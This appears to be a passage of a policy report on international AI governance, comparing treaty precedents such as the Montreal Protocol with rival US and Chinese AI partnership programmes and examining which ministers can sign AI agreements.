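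Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has asked for compensation and for the power to cut off a system in an emergency. How much a government can cut off depends on where the system runs. If a ministry uses a model over the internet, the government can stop paying and block the connection. If an AI agent is attacking a bank from servers abroad, the government can block some of the traffic, but only the developer or the host state can stop the agent. Local police can reach copies of an open-weight model only on machines inside the country. The useful part of a cut-off offer is therefore a developer's promise to act on a foreign government's emergency call within minutes or hours, with a contact who answers at night.

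The same governments also worry that somebody else will cut them off, as the American commerce secretary did to foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in Geneva for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to Tanner and colleagues. This is compatible with a buyer's wish to be able to stop the service itself, since the buyer only wants to prevent the seller's government from stopping it without warning. A treaty could set a notice period for export restrictions on models already in use in hospitals or tax offices. The American government would surely want an exception for national security, though, which might be broad enough to make the rule ineffective.

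### The fear of being locked out

Many governments without frontier AI suspect that safety rules will keep them behind. The economist Ha-Joon Chang argued in *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002) that rich countries had grown behind tariffs and then pressed poorer ones to give theirs up. A cap on training could work in a similar way, since it would stop newcomers at a level that American and Chinese companies have already passed. Testing requirements could also hold newcomers back, though less visibly, because much of the cost is the same for small and large developers and is therefore a heavier burden on small ones.

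The standard reply is that frontier rules would not restrict what latecomers need, and the arithmetic mostly supports this. Eight H100s running for a month at 40% of their peak perform about 8 × 10^21 operations. That is less than a hundredth of the ceiling of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues propose, which is low compared with other proposals. A health ministry could adapt a model for its clinics every month without coming near the limit. The UN panel argued that countries taking this route can also avoid many of the risks of AI.

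The reply is weaker for countries that want to build large models themselves, such as India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, because the cap would be a real sacrifice for them. The reply also depends on someone continuing to publish open-weight models, since a ministry can't adapt a model that no one has released. A rule that discouraged publication would block the approach the panel recommends. The cap may also have to come down as algorithms improve, so a government that finds it harmless today can't be sure it will stay that way.

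Telling these governments that their fear is mistaken will not reassure them. Drafters could write the exemption for small-scale work into the treaty, give latecomers a vote on any proposal to lower the ceiling, and make the limits expire unless members renew them. The drawback of an expiry date is that it gives every member a chance to hold up renewal.

### What the ozone treaty paid for

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of rich countries paying poorer ones to join an agreement on technology. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Every UN member has since joined.

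The original Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Americans used more than a kilogram each. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988, and Egypt, Nigeria and Kenya followed that year, so a grace period was enough for some developing countries.

It was not enough for China and India, which had about 1.9 billion people between them and planned to put refrigerators in many of their homes. At 0.3 kilograms per person, they could have used 570,000 tonnes a year, around half of what the whole world used in 1986. Both governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes, and both stayed out.

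The parties responded in London in June 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund. Its budget for 1991 to 1993 was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined. In practice, the extra money was $40 million each for China and India, or about four cents per inhabitant across the two countries. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, and the budget rose to $240 million.

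Several features of the fund made the promise believable. Developed countries pay according to the UN's scale of contributions, which reflects national income, so they don't each have to decide how much to give. The money covers the "agreed incremental costs" of complying, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. Developing and developed countries have seven seats each on the executive committee, and any vote requires a majority in both groups. In the London text, the parties also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on the money and technology arriving. Donors protected themselves by adding that the fund set no precedent for other environmental problems.

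The Montreal Protocol's trade limits put pressure on countries that stayed out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. As more countries joined, non-members had fewer buyers and suppliers. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, stayed out at first and joined in 1992. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gave the trade limits much of the credit for full participation. The treaty's funding for developing countries arrived at about the same time as the limits, so their effects are difficult to separate, but China and India had openly asked for the money.

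The same deal would be harder to make for AI than it was for CFCs. Chemical companies were developing substitutes in the late 1980s and stood to profit from selling them, but no company has a safe substitute for a frontier model to sell. An engineer can also check the cost of converting a factory, while there is no agreed figure for what a country gives up by not training a model, and most governments have no frontier AI industry to convert.

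The grace period also transfers badly to AI. A country that used CFCs for ten more years added a limited amount of gas, and the ozone layer could recover later. If the performance of leading AI supercomputers keeps doubling every nine months, it will grow about ten-thousandfold in ten years, so a ten-year exemption from a training limit could defeat the limit. A grace period makes more sense for duties such as setting up a reporting office, where a late start does less harm.

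The trade limits had strong backing because the United States, the largest user of CFCs, wanted the treaty and had already ratified it. In AI, the United States is the country most likely to reject a global regime, and it has three quarters of the computing power. Members could refuse to buy from American companies, but that would cut them off from most of the best models. If the United States and China both joined, the limits would work very well against everyone else, which is what the latecomers fear.

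### The nuclear bargain

The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which took effect in 1970, set out a different exchange. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, all parties promised to share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Around 190 states have joined, so the offer was good enough for nearly all governments. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and all three built weapons.

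Many treaty members complain that the rewards have been uneven. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment, even to states that had kept their promises. In 2008 the group made an exception that let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which had stayed outside the treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical help, in areas such as cancer treatment and crop breeding, depends largely on voluntary contributions. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons more than fifty years after the treaty took effect.

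The lesson for AI is mostly to draft specific promises. If an agreement promises the "fullest possible" exchange, the supplier decides what is possible. It is much easier to check whether a supplier has provided a set number of computing hours each year to any member that passes an inspection. Suppliers would still have a security reason to withhold some things, because the chips that run a crop model can also run a cyberattack, but they could list those things in advance.

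### Pressure instead of payment

The Financial Action Task Force has got countries to follow its rules at very little expense to itself. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it has about 40 members. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 countries and territories that it considered uncooperative, including the Philippines, Russia, Panama and several small Caribbean and Pacific islands. None were then members. The task force added eight more names in 2001. The Philippines passed its first law against money laundering that September, just before a deadline for sanctions, and by October 2006 the list was empty.

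The task force has since moved to a system with a "black list" for the worst cases and a "grey list" for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under supervision. Much of the pressure comes from banks, which check transactions with listed countries more closely or avoid them, as Julia Morse describes in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022). IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. More than 200 countries and territories have now committed to its standards.

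A list for AI could name countries that host large clusters without allowing inspections. Chip sellers, cloud companies and insurers would then enforce it, as banks enforce such lists in finance. This might be quite effective against compute havens, which need a steady supply of advanced chips.

Grey-listing would be a poor way to get incident reports. A government that has no response team will fail an assessment even if it is willing to report, and listing it takes away money that it could have spent on a team. Listing also tends to produce the laws that assessors look for, and the political scientist J. C. Sharman has argued that many developing countries adopted rules against money laundering with little sign that the rules worked. Listing causes resentment too. Barbados, the host of the Bridgetown summit, was on the grey list from February 2020 to February 2024, so its officials know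 what it is like to be assessed by a club of larger economies.

### The Global Fund and what it has received

The main offer is a proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a fund in 2024, and Guterres set out a design in his July 2025 report. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend it over two to four years, mainly in countries with little computing power, few specialists and usually no AI strategy. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. The comparison is true of companies with annual sales above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Apple.

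The report counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are among the least developed, are landlocked or are small islands. If the fund served all of them equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million in total. That could pay for a training programme, language data and a lot of rented computing power, but not for a large data centre. Guterres proposed starting with a smaller group of countries, which would give each of them more but leave the others waiting.

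The fund was still a proposal in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so it had no money to hand out. The 2025 report describes types of donor but names no government or company that has pledged. All contributions would be voluntary, with governments and philanthropies providing the core funding. The UN had trouble finding money even for the Geneva meeting, for which members approved no new regular budget funding. Its list of four contributors to travel costs for participants from developing countries includes only one government body, Slovakia's foreign ministry.

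Guterres also suggested less usual sources, such as donations from large technology platforms of between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower. He cited the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge is compulsory for passengers in countries such as France, however, while the platforms could stop donating at any time.

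Another suggestion was to sell bonds against donors' future payments, as the vaccine alliance Gavi has done. Investors bought the vaccine bonds because governments had made legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. Such long repayment suits vaccines, which protect a child for decades, much better than chips, which would be scrapped long before donors finished repaying the bonds. Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if it spent the same amount on AI skills and institutions. That would reach some of the countries that most need help, but creditors would have to give up money they expected to get back.

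Other announcements involve larger sums. A summit in Rwanda in April 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa, and the EU announced €200 billion of investment, mainly for Europe. Guterres warned in his report that many such announcements were preliminary and that several had no clear source of money. He calculated that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recent announcements. The United States and China also have programmes, each with its own conditions.

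Help in kind has made more progress than cash. In Geneva, Guterres announced a network of national centres that will exchange training and expertise, and an online hub listed more than 350 commitments and initiatives from governments, companies and others. Companies can give computing credits or courses at little cost and gain future customers. These offers are useful, but their number is a poor guide to their value, because a country can't plan a five-year programme around credits that run out after one year.

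The ozone fund, known as the Multilateral Fund, paid countries to comply with a treaty, whereas the proposed AI fund would pay for capacity without asking recipients to accept any rule on frontier AI. This difference matters more than the fund's size, because the AI fund by itself would not bring recipients into an agreement on safety. Guterres's report suggests releasing money as countries reach milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. An organiser could add safety milestones, such as a working incident office or a test set in the main national language.

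Such an arrangement need not cost much. If an incident office with ten staff cost $1 million a year, which is only a guess, offices in all 92 vulnerable countries would cost $276 million over three years. That is close to the Multilateral Fund's first budget in cash terms and about half of it after inflation. Treasuries might approve this more readily than $3 billion, because the money would buy reports that their own banks and hospitals need. Recipients could fairly object that this pays for what rich countries want and leaves out the computing power they asked for, so the offer would have to include some computing power too.

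Whoever makes the offer will need to do it soon, because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for the money.

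## Competing offers from the United States and China

Anyone organising an agreement on AI rules competes with the United States and China, which both offer other governments technology and partnership. In the summer of 2026, each collected signatures for such a programme, three weeks apart, and neither asked for much in return. An organiser with a draft rule on testing and no budget has a harder time getting signatures, although a government can sign all three.

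### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented it as a response to poorer countries' calls to close the digital divide. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped the leaders' session there.

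On 16 July 2026, the day before the next Shanghai conference opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan's AI minister, the foreign ministers of Laos and Pakistan, and a senior Kremlin official among the signatories. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Guterres attended, even though the new body is outside the UN system. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. Ministers signed for Brunei and Togo and diplomats for the other six, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

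Officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so most delegations had not signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 signatories have nearly half the world's population. By UN figures, the share is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

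The agreement promises members services but doesn't specify how much of each they will get. In an analysis of its articles, the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) lists functions such as matching members' needs with suppliers, helping with capacity-building and aligning technical standards. China itself has made firmer promises, including 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in several developing regions, and wider access to a Chinese weather-warning system called Mazu, according to Starr (2026), in *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*.

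CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) describes the training as being for developing countries in general, so a government may not have to join to get it. A thousand places a year, divided among about 130 developing countries, is fewer than eight each.

In return, members pay annual dues. The scale follows that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes of contribution and an extra one for the least developed countries. Companies and individuals can also give money if the members approve. A member can leave with a year's notice, once it has paid what it owes.

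Every member has a seat on the Council, which makes decisions that a Secretariat carries out. If the Council can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must be present. With 37 members, 25 would make a quorum, and 17 of those 25 could pass a decision if nobody abstained. Magliveras describes no Chinese veto, so the other members could outvote China, but they may be reluctant to because China hosts the organisation and supplies most of the technology.

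The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could then start work with three members, two of whom would make a quorum. On 24 August 2026 he wrote as though the agreement had not yet taken effect, and it is unclear whether three states have ratified it since. The 37 countries are signatories until they ratify, though news reports usually call them "members". SESEC reported that WAICO's leadership was also unsettled.

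### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

The American offer has two texts. The first is the Pax Silica declaration on supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists the seven original signatories of December 2025 as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India signed in February 2026 and the Philippines in April. Ten more signatories at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June brought the total to 24, and ITIF counted 25 by August. Some counts are higher because they include Taiwan, which takes part but has not signed, as Focus Taiwan (2026) explains.

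The second text is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which the United States and 34 others signed at the June summit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published it in full. Signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan joint research on energy and minerals, and want to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders. They will also "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack", meaning chips, data centres, models and applications together.

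The announced funding is modest. The three awards that the State Department plans for speeding up shipments of chips and minerals would total at most $150 million, a twentieth of what Guterres wants for his proposed Global Fund. According to Tanner and colleagues, the money comes from a fund that Congress created under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law on semiconductor manufacturing, and that the department has since repurposed. The awards would pay for a customs and tracking system, which would be of little use to a country with no chips to ship.

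Partners are probably more interested in private investment and access to American chips. The Philippines has set aside 4,000 acres on Luzon for an industrial zone under the initiative, according to Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* (2026). The return on that land depends on companies that have not signed any agreement.

The declaration is non-binding, so its formal conditions are light. Focus Taiwan reports a commitment to reduce "excessive dependencies, including on China", but there is no penalty for ignoring it. The practical conditions are in the licences for advanced chips. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has offered to show continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). A government that wants large numbers of these chips will probably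 be asked for something similar.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, less than two weeks before the Washington summit, an American order cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were then Anthropic's newest models. A chip already in Nairobi keeps working after an export ban, but users lose access to a model on the company's own machines when the company blocks their accounts.

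Critics quickly connected the order with the sales campaign. Cameron Kerry of Brookings, one of Tanner's co-authors on the review of that summer's summits, argued in the title of a 1 July article that the embargo "scorches its hopes to export American AI". The article is in the review's reading list. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's troubles with the administration's stated commitment to deregulation.

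Little seems to have changed after the order, since ten new partners joined Pax Silica two weeks later. On 1 July the United Arab Emirates' commercial attaché in Washington wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) that her country was "all in on the United States" for AI.

This is weak evidence of trust, though. Governments had probably settled most of those signatures before 12 June, and an embassy whose country is waiting for chip licences will not complain in public. Contracts would be better evidence. They could show, for example, whether foreign ministries still buy American models without a second supplier, but there are no good figures on that yet. The order gave every buyer a good reason to keep a substitute ready, which probably matters more than any change in what diplomats say.

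Many Chinese models are open-weight, which makes China's offer more attractive because a ministry that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing or Washington later decides. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's comparison of an open-source approach with American export controls. The comparison is too favourable to China, which could stop publishing new models at any time. A ministry also needs chips to run a downloaded model, and the best ones are American designs.

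### Which countries joined which programme

The table covers the 193 UN members. It uses the 37 signatories of the WAICO agreement at the end of July 2026 and the 24 signatories of Pax Silica that Starr listed that month. An asterisk marks the first signatories of the Call for Control, the Norwegian and Finnish appeal for oversight of frontier AI, as listed on 21 September on the President of the Republic of Finland's page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). By 20 November, 32 states had signed the call, so a dozen later signatories have no asterisk.

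| Joined | UN members | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | Kazakhstan* |
| Pax Silica only | 22 | Argentina, Australia\*, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Finland\*, Germany\*, Greece, India, Israel, Japan, Netherlands\*, Norway\*, Panama, Philippines, Qatar, Singapore\*, South Korea, Sweden, United Arab Emirates\*, United Kingdom, United States |
| Pax Silica only through the EU's signature | 22 | Denmark\*, Estonia\*, Ireland\*, Latvia\*, Spain\* and 17 other EU members |
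| WAICO only | 36 | Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Brunei, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Dominica, Ethiopia, Georgia, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya\*, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa\*, Sudan, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Togo, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Vietnam, Zambia |
| Neither | 112 | Bahrain\*, Canada\*, Iceland\*, Moldova\*, Türkiye\* and 107 others, including Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia |

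The European Commission also signed the call. The table leaves out the AI Opportunity statement, which had 35 signatories. Pax Silica had 24, so at least 11 governments or regions outside it, including Bahrain, must have signed the statement. Some countries in the last row have therefore accepted part of the American offer.

Only Kazakhstan has signed up to both programmes, and it did so within three weeks. If the other governments had chosen each programme independently, about four would be on both lists. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they are not evidence that joining both is a popular way to hedge. The overlap is small partly because WAICO is open to any state, while the United States has been more selective about its partners, so a country that joined only the Chinese programme may never have been invited to the American one.

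Governments hedge in other ways. Kenya attended the G7 summit as a guest in June, became a founding signatory of WAICO in July and signed the Call for Control in September. Brazil also attended the G7 before it signed in Shanghai. Malaysia signed with China, but it is the world's fourth-largest net exporter of AI hardware, according to IMF figures that Starr cites. It therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with American buyers. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, said WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica.

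South-East Asia is split. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed with China, Singapore and the Philippines have signed with the United States, and Thailand and Timor-Leste have signed with neither. An organiser who needs ASEAN's consensus will have to deal with both camps at once.

The overlap with the Call for Control is more encouraging. Eight of the 23 countries that themselves signed Pax Silica were on the first list for the Call, compared with three of WAICO's 37. Norway and Finland are both in Pax Silica and presumably approached friendly governments first, which could explain much of the gap. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the American statement in favour of pro-growth regulation in June, and three months later signed a call for mandatory testing before release. Neither government seems to have thought it had to choose between the two positions, or perhaps neither took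 both texts very seriously.

The 112 countries in the last row, which have signed with neither the United States nor China, are the obvious ones to approach first. They include 41 of Africa's 54 states; the other 13 have signed only with China.

### The case for each programme, and against it

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, argues that no other group exists to manage an AI economy. According to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), he presents Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact and its idea of "digital sovereignty", which he thinks would lead countries to duplicate each other's spending. He has a point about cost, since a country of five million people would waste a great deal of money building its own chips, cloud and models. But specialising makes sense only if a country can count on its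 suppliers, and the order to Anthropic came less than two weeks before Helberg's summit.

Other critics doubt that the programme has a clear purpose. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* called the first choice of partners a bit haphazard and noted that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China in the week of the launch, which fits poorly with a campaign against dependence on China. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, reports complaints that the initiative is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing Canada and Mexico, though he still thinks it well placed among groups of its kind. The Carnegie Endowment reads it as the front end of an effort to sell American technology, which may not deter a government that wants to buy it.

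Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that WAICO gives developing countries a stronger voice. This is China's best argument to the 118 countries left out of the earlier initiatives, because each WAICO member has a vote.

A vote is worth less to a government without staff who can assess the drafts. SESEC observes that most signatories have limited technical capacity and asks whether they will end up adopting Chinese-led standards by default. This could happen without any pressure if Chinese engineers wrote most of the proposals, other members had few grounds for objecting, and ministries then bought products that met the standard, many of them Chinese. Russia also has products to sell, and its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said openly that Moscow would use its membership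 to promote Russian AI abroad.

### Rules on AI risk, or trade and technology

Both programmes are mainly about trade and technology, the American one almost entirely. The word "innovation" appears eight times in the AI Opportunity statement, while "safety" and "risk" do not appear. According to Tanner and colleagues, a US executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary domestic testing scheme in which developers give the federal government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The joint statement gives partner countries no part in that scheme and no right to see what officials find.

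WAICO gives more attention to risk. One of its four purposes is to address the risks of AI collectively, and one of its functions is to align members' governance rules. But according to Magliveras, no member has to test a model, report an incident or limit a training run, and the organisation covers only civilian AI. He thinks it could later adopt binding principles without a new treaty. Seventeen governments could in theory pass them, though members seem unlikely to accept strict limits from a body that many of them joined for training and technology. A separate Chinese initiative comes closer to a safety measure. In Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models.

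Chip monitoring under Pax Silica may be the most useful part of either offer for someone writing AI rules. A limit on training needs a way to find out where advanced chips are and how they are being used, which G42 says it can show. The United Arab Emirates has proposed a similar platform for all Pax Silica members. It would serve American export controls first, and China would not trust it as it stands, but if it worked in a dozen countries, inspectors could adapt it.

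The organiser of an agreement can't match the technology that the United States and China offer, and shouldn't ask governments to give it up. Rules on testing and incident reports should apply to a model wherever it comes from, because a draft that targeted one country's suppliers would drive away most of that country's partners before the talks began.

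## Choosing who negotiates: what an AI minister can and cannot commit to

Once an organiser has a draft, each government has to decide whom to send to discuss it. For the few governments that have an AI minister, a member of the government whose title and main duty concern artificial intelligence, that minister seems the natural choice. AI ministers' powers vary widely. Any of them can endorse a declaration, but to sign a treaty they normally need written permission from their president, prime minister or foreign minister.

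### Four ministers and a piece of software

The United Arab Emirates created the first AI minister post in October 2017. Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum gave it to Omar Al Olama, a 27-year-old from his office, with the rank of minister of state. According to GovInsider's *UAE appoints Minister for Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to make the Emirates the "world's most prepared country" for AI. Al Olama still held the post in July 2026, when Ekantipur's *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026), a Nepali article on countries with AI ministers, credited him with putting a chief AI officer in every ministry and with a scheme to train 100,000 programmers. He also sat on the UN advisory body that counted 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives. Its members served in a personal capacity and could not commit their governments.

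Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former political journalist, minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation on 13 May 2025. This is a full cabinet post, as Lin notes in *Canada appoints first AI minister*, although Solomon is also responsible for southern Ontario's development agency. He took on a campaign promise of 2.5 billion Canadian dollars for broadband and data centres, according to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*. His officials belong to the Department of Industry, which supports him under the Government of Canada's *Order Designating the Department of Industry to Provide Support to the Minister* (2025).

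Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September 2026, according to the British Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Four days later he discussed an international organisation for AI safety with his G7 counterparts, as Karadeglija reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney had already raised the idea with other leaders as a "technology stability" board. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, according to paNOW's *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026).

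Kazakhstan's minister has the highest rank of the four. On 18 September 2025, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a decree that turned the existing digital ministry into a Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, led by a minister with the rank of deputy prime minister. The post therefore came with a working ministry, though the cabinet had to redistribute some staff. Asia-Plus, a Tajik news agency, reported that the ministry's main mission is to modernise the economy with AI. The minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, has promoted a national supercomputing centre and taken part in UN meetings on AI. Kazakhstan's AI minister also signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026.

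Albania appears on most lists of AI ministers because of Diella, a software assistant. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it the title of minister in autumn 2025 and assigned it to monitor public tenders to prevent corruption. The opposition called this a propaganda fantasy and threatened to go to court, according to Ekantipur. Diella directs no officials and has no role in AI policy or international talks, and a human must answer for its actions.

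The United Kingdom had a junior AI minister from March 2023. On 20 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promoted Kanishka Narayan to minister of state and asked him to attend cabinet, making him the first British AI minister to do so, as Stanciuc reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* explains that he attends without being a full member and that more senior ministers in his two departments control the spending, so "cabinet-level" slightly overstates his position.

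Narayan's brief ranges from semiconductors and robotics to the AI Security Institute, the British body that tests frontier models, according to his official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*. He also leads a new AI taskforce, but its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce reports to both Narayan and the country's top civil servant, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), a government press release. A foreign negotiator might reasonably be unsure which of them to contact.

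### Who can sign a treaty

Article 7 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who can represent a state in making a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act needed to conclude a treaty because of the office they hold. Ambassadors can adopt the text of a treaty with their host country, and accredited delegates can do so at a conference, but adoption only fixes the wording. Anyone else normally needs "full powers", a document authorising a named person to act for the state. Governments can do without the document if their practice or the circumstances show that they intended to.

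For treaties kept by the UN secretary-general, the United Nations' *Full Powers Guidelines* (2009) exempt only the same three office-holders from needing full powers. Everyone else needs a short document, signed by one of the three or someone acting in their place, that gives the treaty's title and expressly authorises the signature. The Council of Europe's *Model of Full Powers of Signature* lets a state authorise signature with or without a reservation as to ratification. Without the reservation, the signature can bind the state at once if the treaty allows that.

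An AI minister can sign a treaty if the foreign ministry has prepared the paperwork authorising it. Kazakhstan's AI minister presumably had this authority in Shanghai. Britain had its justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 because the ceremony took place at a meeting of justice ministers in Vilnius. Under Article 8 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signature without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

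It is less clear whether a minister's spoken promises bind the state. In a case before the International Court of Justice (2006), the Democratic Republic of the Congo argued that a speech by Rwanda's justice minister to a UN human rights body had committed Rwanda to withdrawing a reservation to a treaty. The court rejected the argument because the speech was too vague. But it would not rule out that a justice minister can bind a state on matters within the minister's field, and it thought the same might be true of ministers with technical portfolios. An AI minister who makes a precise public promise to another government therefore takes a legal risk, though probably a small one.

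Calling a text something other than a treaty doesn't remove the risk either. In 1994 the same court held that minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he hadn't meant to make one. Drafters of political texts therefore have good reason to say explicitly that the text is not legally binding.

### What an AI minister can do alone

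Narayan and Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, used such a disclaimer on 12 November 2026. Their text, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Although Micaelsen's title does not mention AI, he and Narayan agreed to explore cooperation on computing power, military AI, research and the testing of advanced models, subject to available resources.

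AI ministers can endorse declarations of this kind if their cabinet colleagues don't object. They can also direct an AI safety institute if their country has one in their portfolio. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 depends on two such institutes. It covers regular exchanges about frontier models' capabilities and risks, work on common security standards, and possible staff exchanges and coordinated tests. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the renewal was announced during Solomon's visit to London. Two institutes can start sharing test methods within weeks, whereas a treaty on testing would take years. But an agreement between institutes can't give either one legal powers, and an institute without them still needs a developer's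 consent to examine a model.

AI ministers can draft national laws, but passing them takes a cabinet and a parliament, so a foreign government should treat an AI minister's promise of legislation as a commitment only to try. Ekantipur reports that Solomon, Canada's AI minister, is preparing rules on data privacy and on how private companies use AI. Canada's previous attempt to regulate AI, part of Bill C-27, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

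### Who signed the Call for Control

Norway and Finland's Call for Control is a useful test of how much weight governments give the post of AI minister. Finland's president published it on 21 September 2026 with 22 names: twelve prime ministers or chancellors, six presidents, three foreign ministers, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Two of the names are from Finland, so the list covers 20 states.

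Twenty-one of the 22 therefore held an office that can bind a state without presenting full powers. The call is not a treaty, so the law did not require this, and an AI minister could have signed, but none did. Carney signed for Canada and Tokayev for Kazakhstan. The Emirates had an AI minister with nearly nine years in the job, but Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the foreign minister and a deputy prime minister, signed for the country. Britain was not on the first list.

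The organisers partly shaped this result. They launched the call at the UN General Assembly, when many leaders are in New York, and left it open to "leaders of other countries". If they had invited AI ministers, they would have got some, just as the ministers' meeting at the 2024 Seoul summit produced a ministerial statement. But the three ministers they did accept, from Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, all ran foreign ministries. This suggests that governments want someone who speaks for the whole government when a text concerns security and relations with Washington and Beijing.

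Foreign ministries also do much of the routine work. India sent Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign affairs minister, to speak at the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva in July, as IANS reported in *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Singh is not the foreign minister, so he would need full powers to sign a treaty, as an AI minister would.

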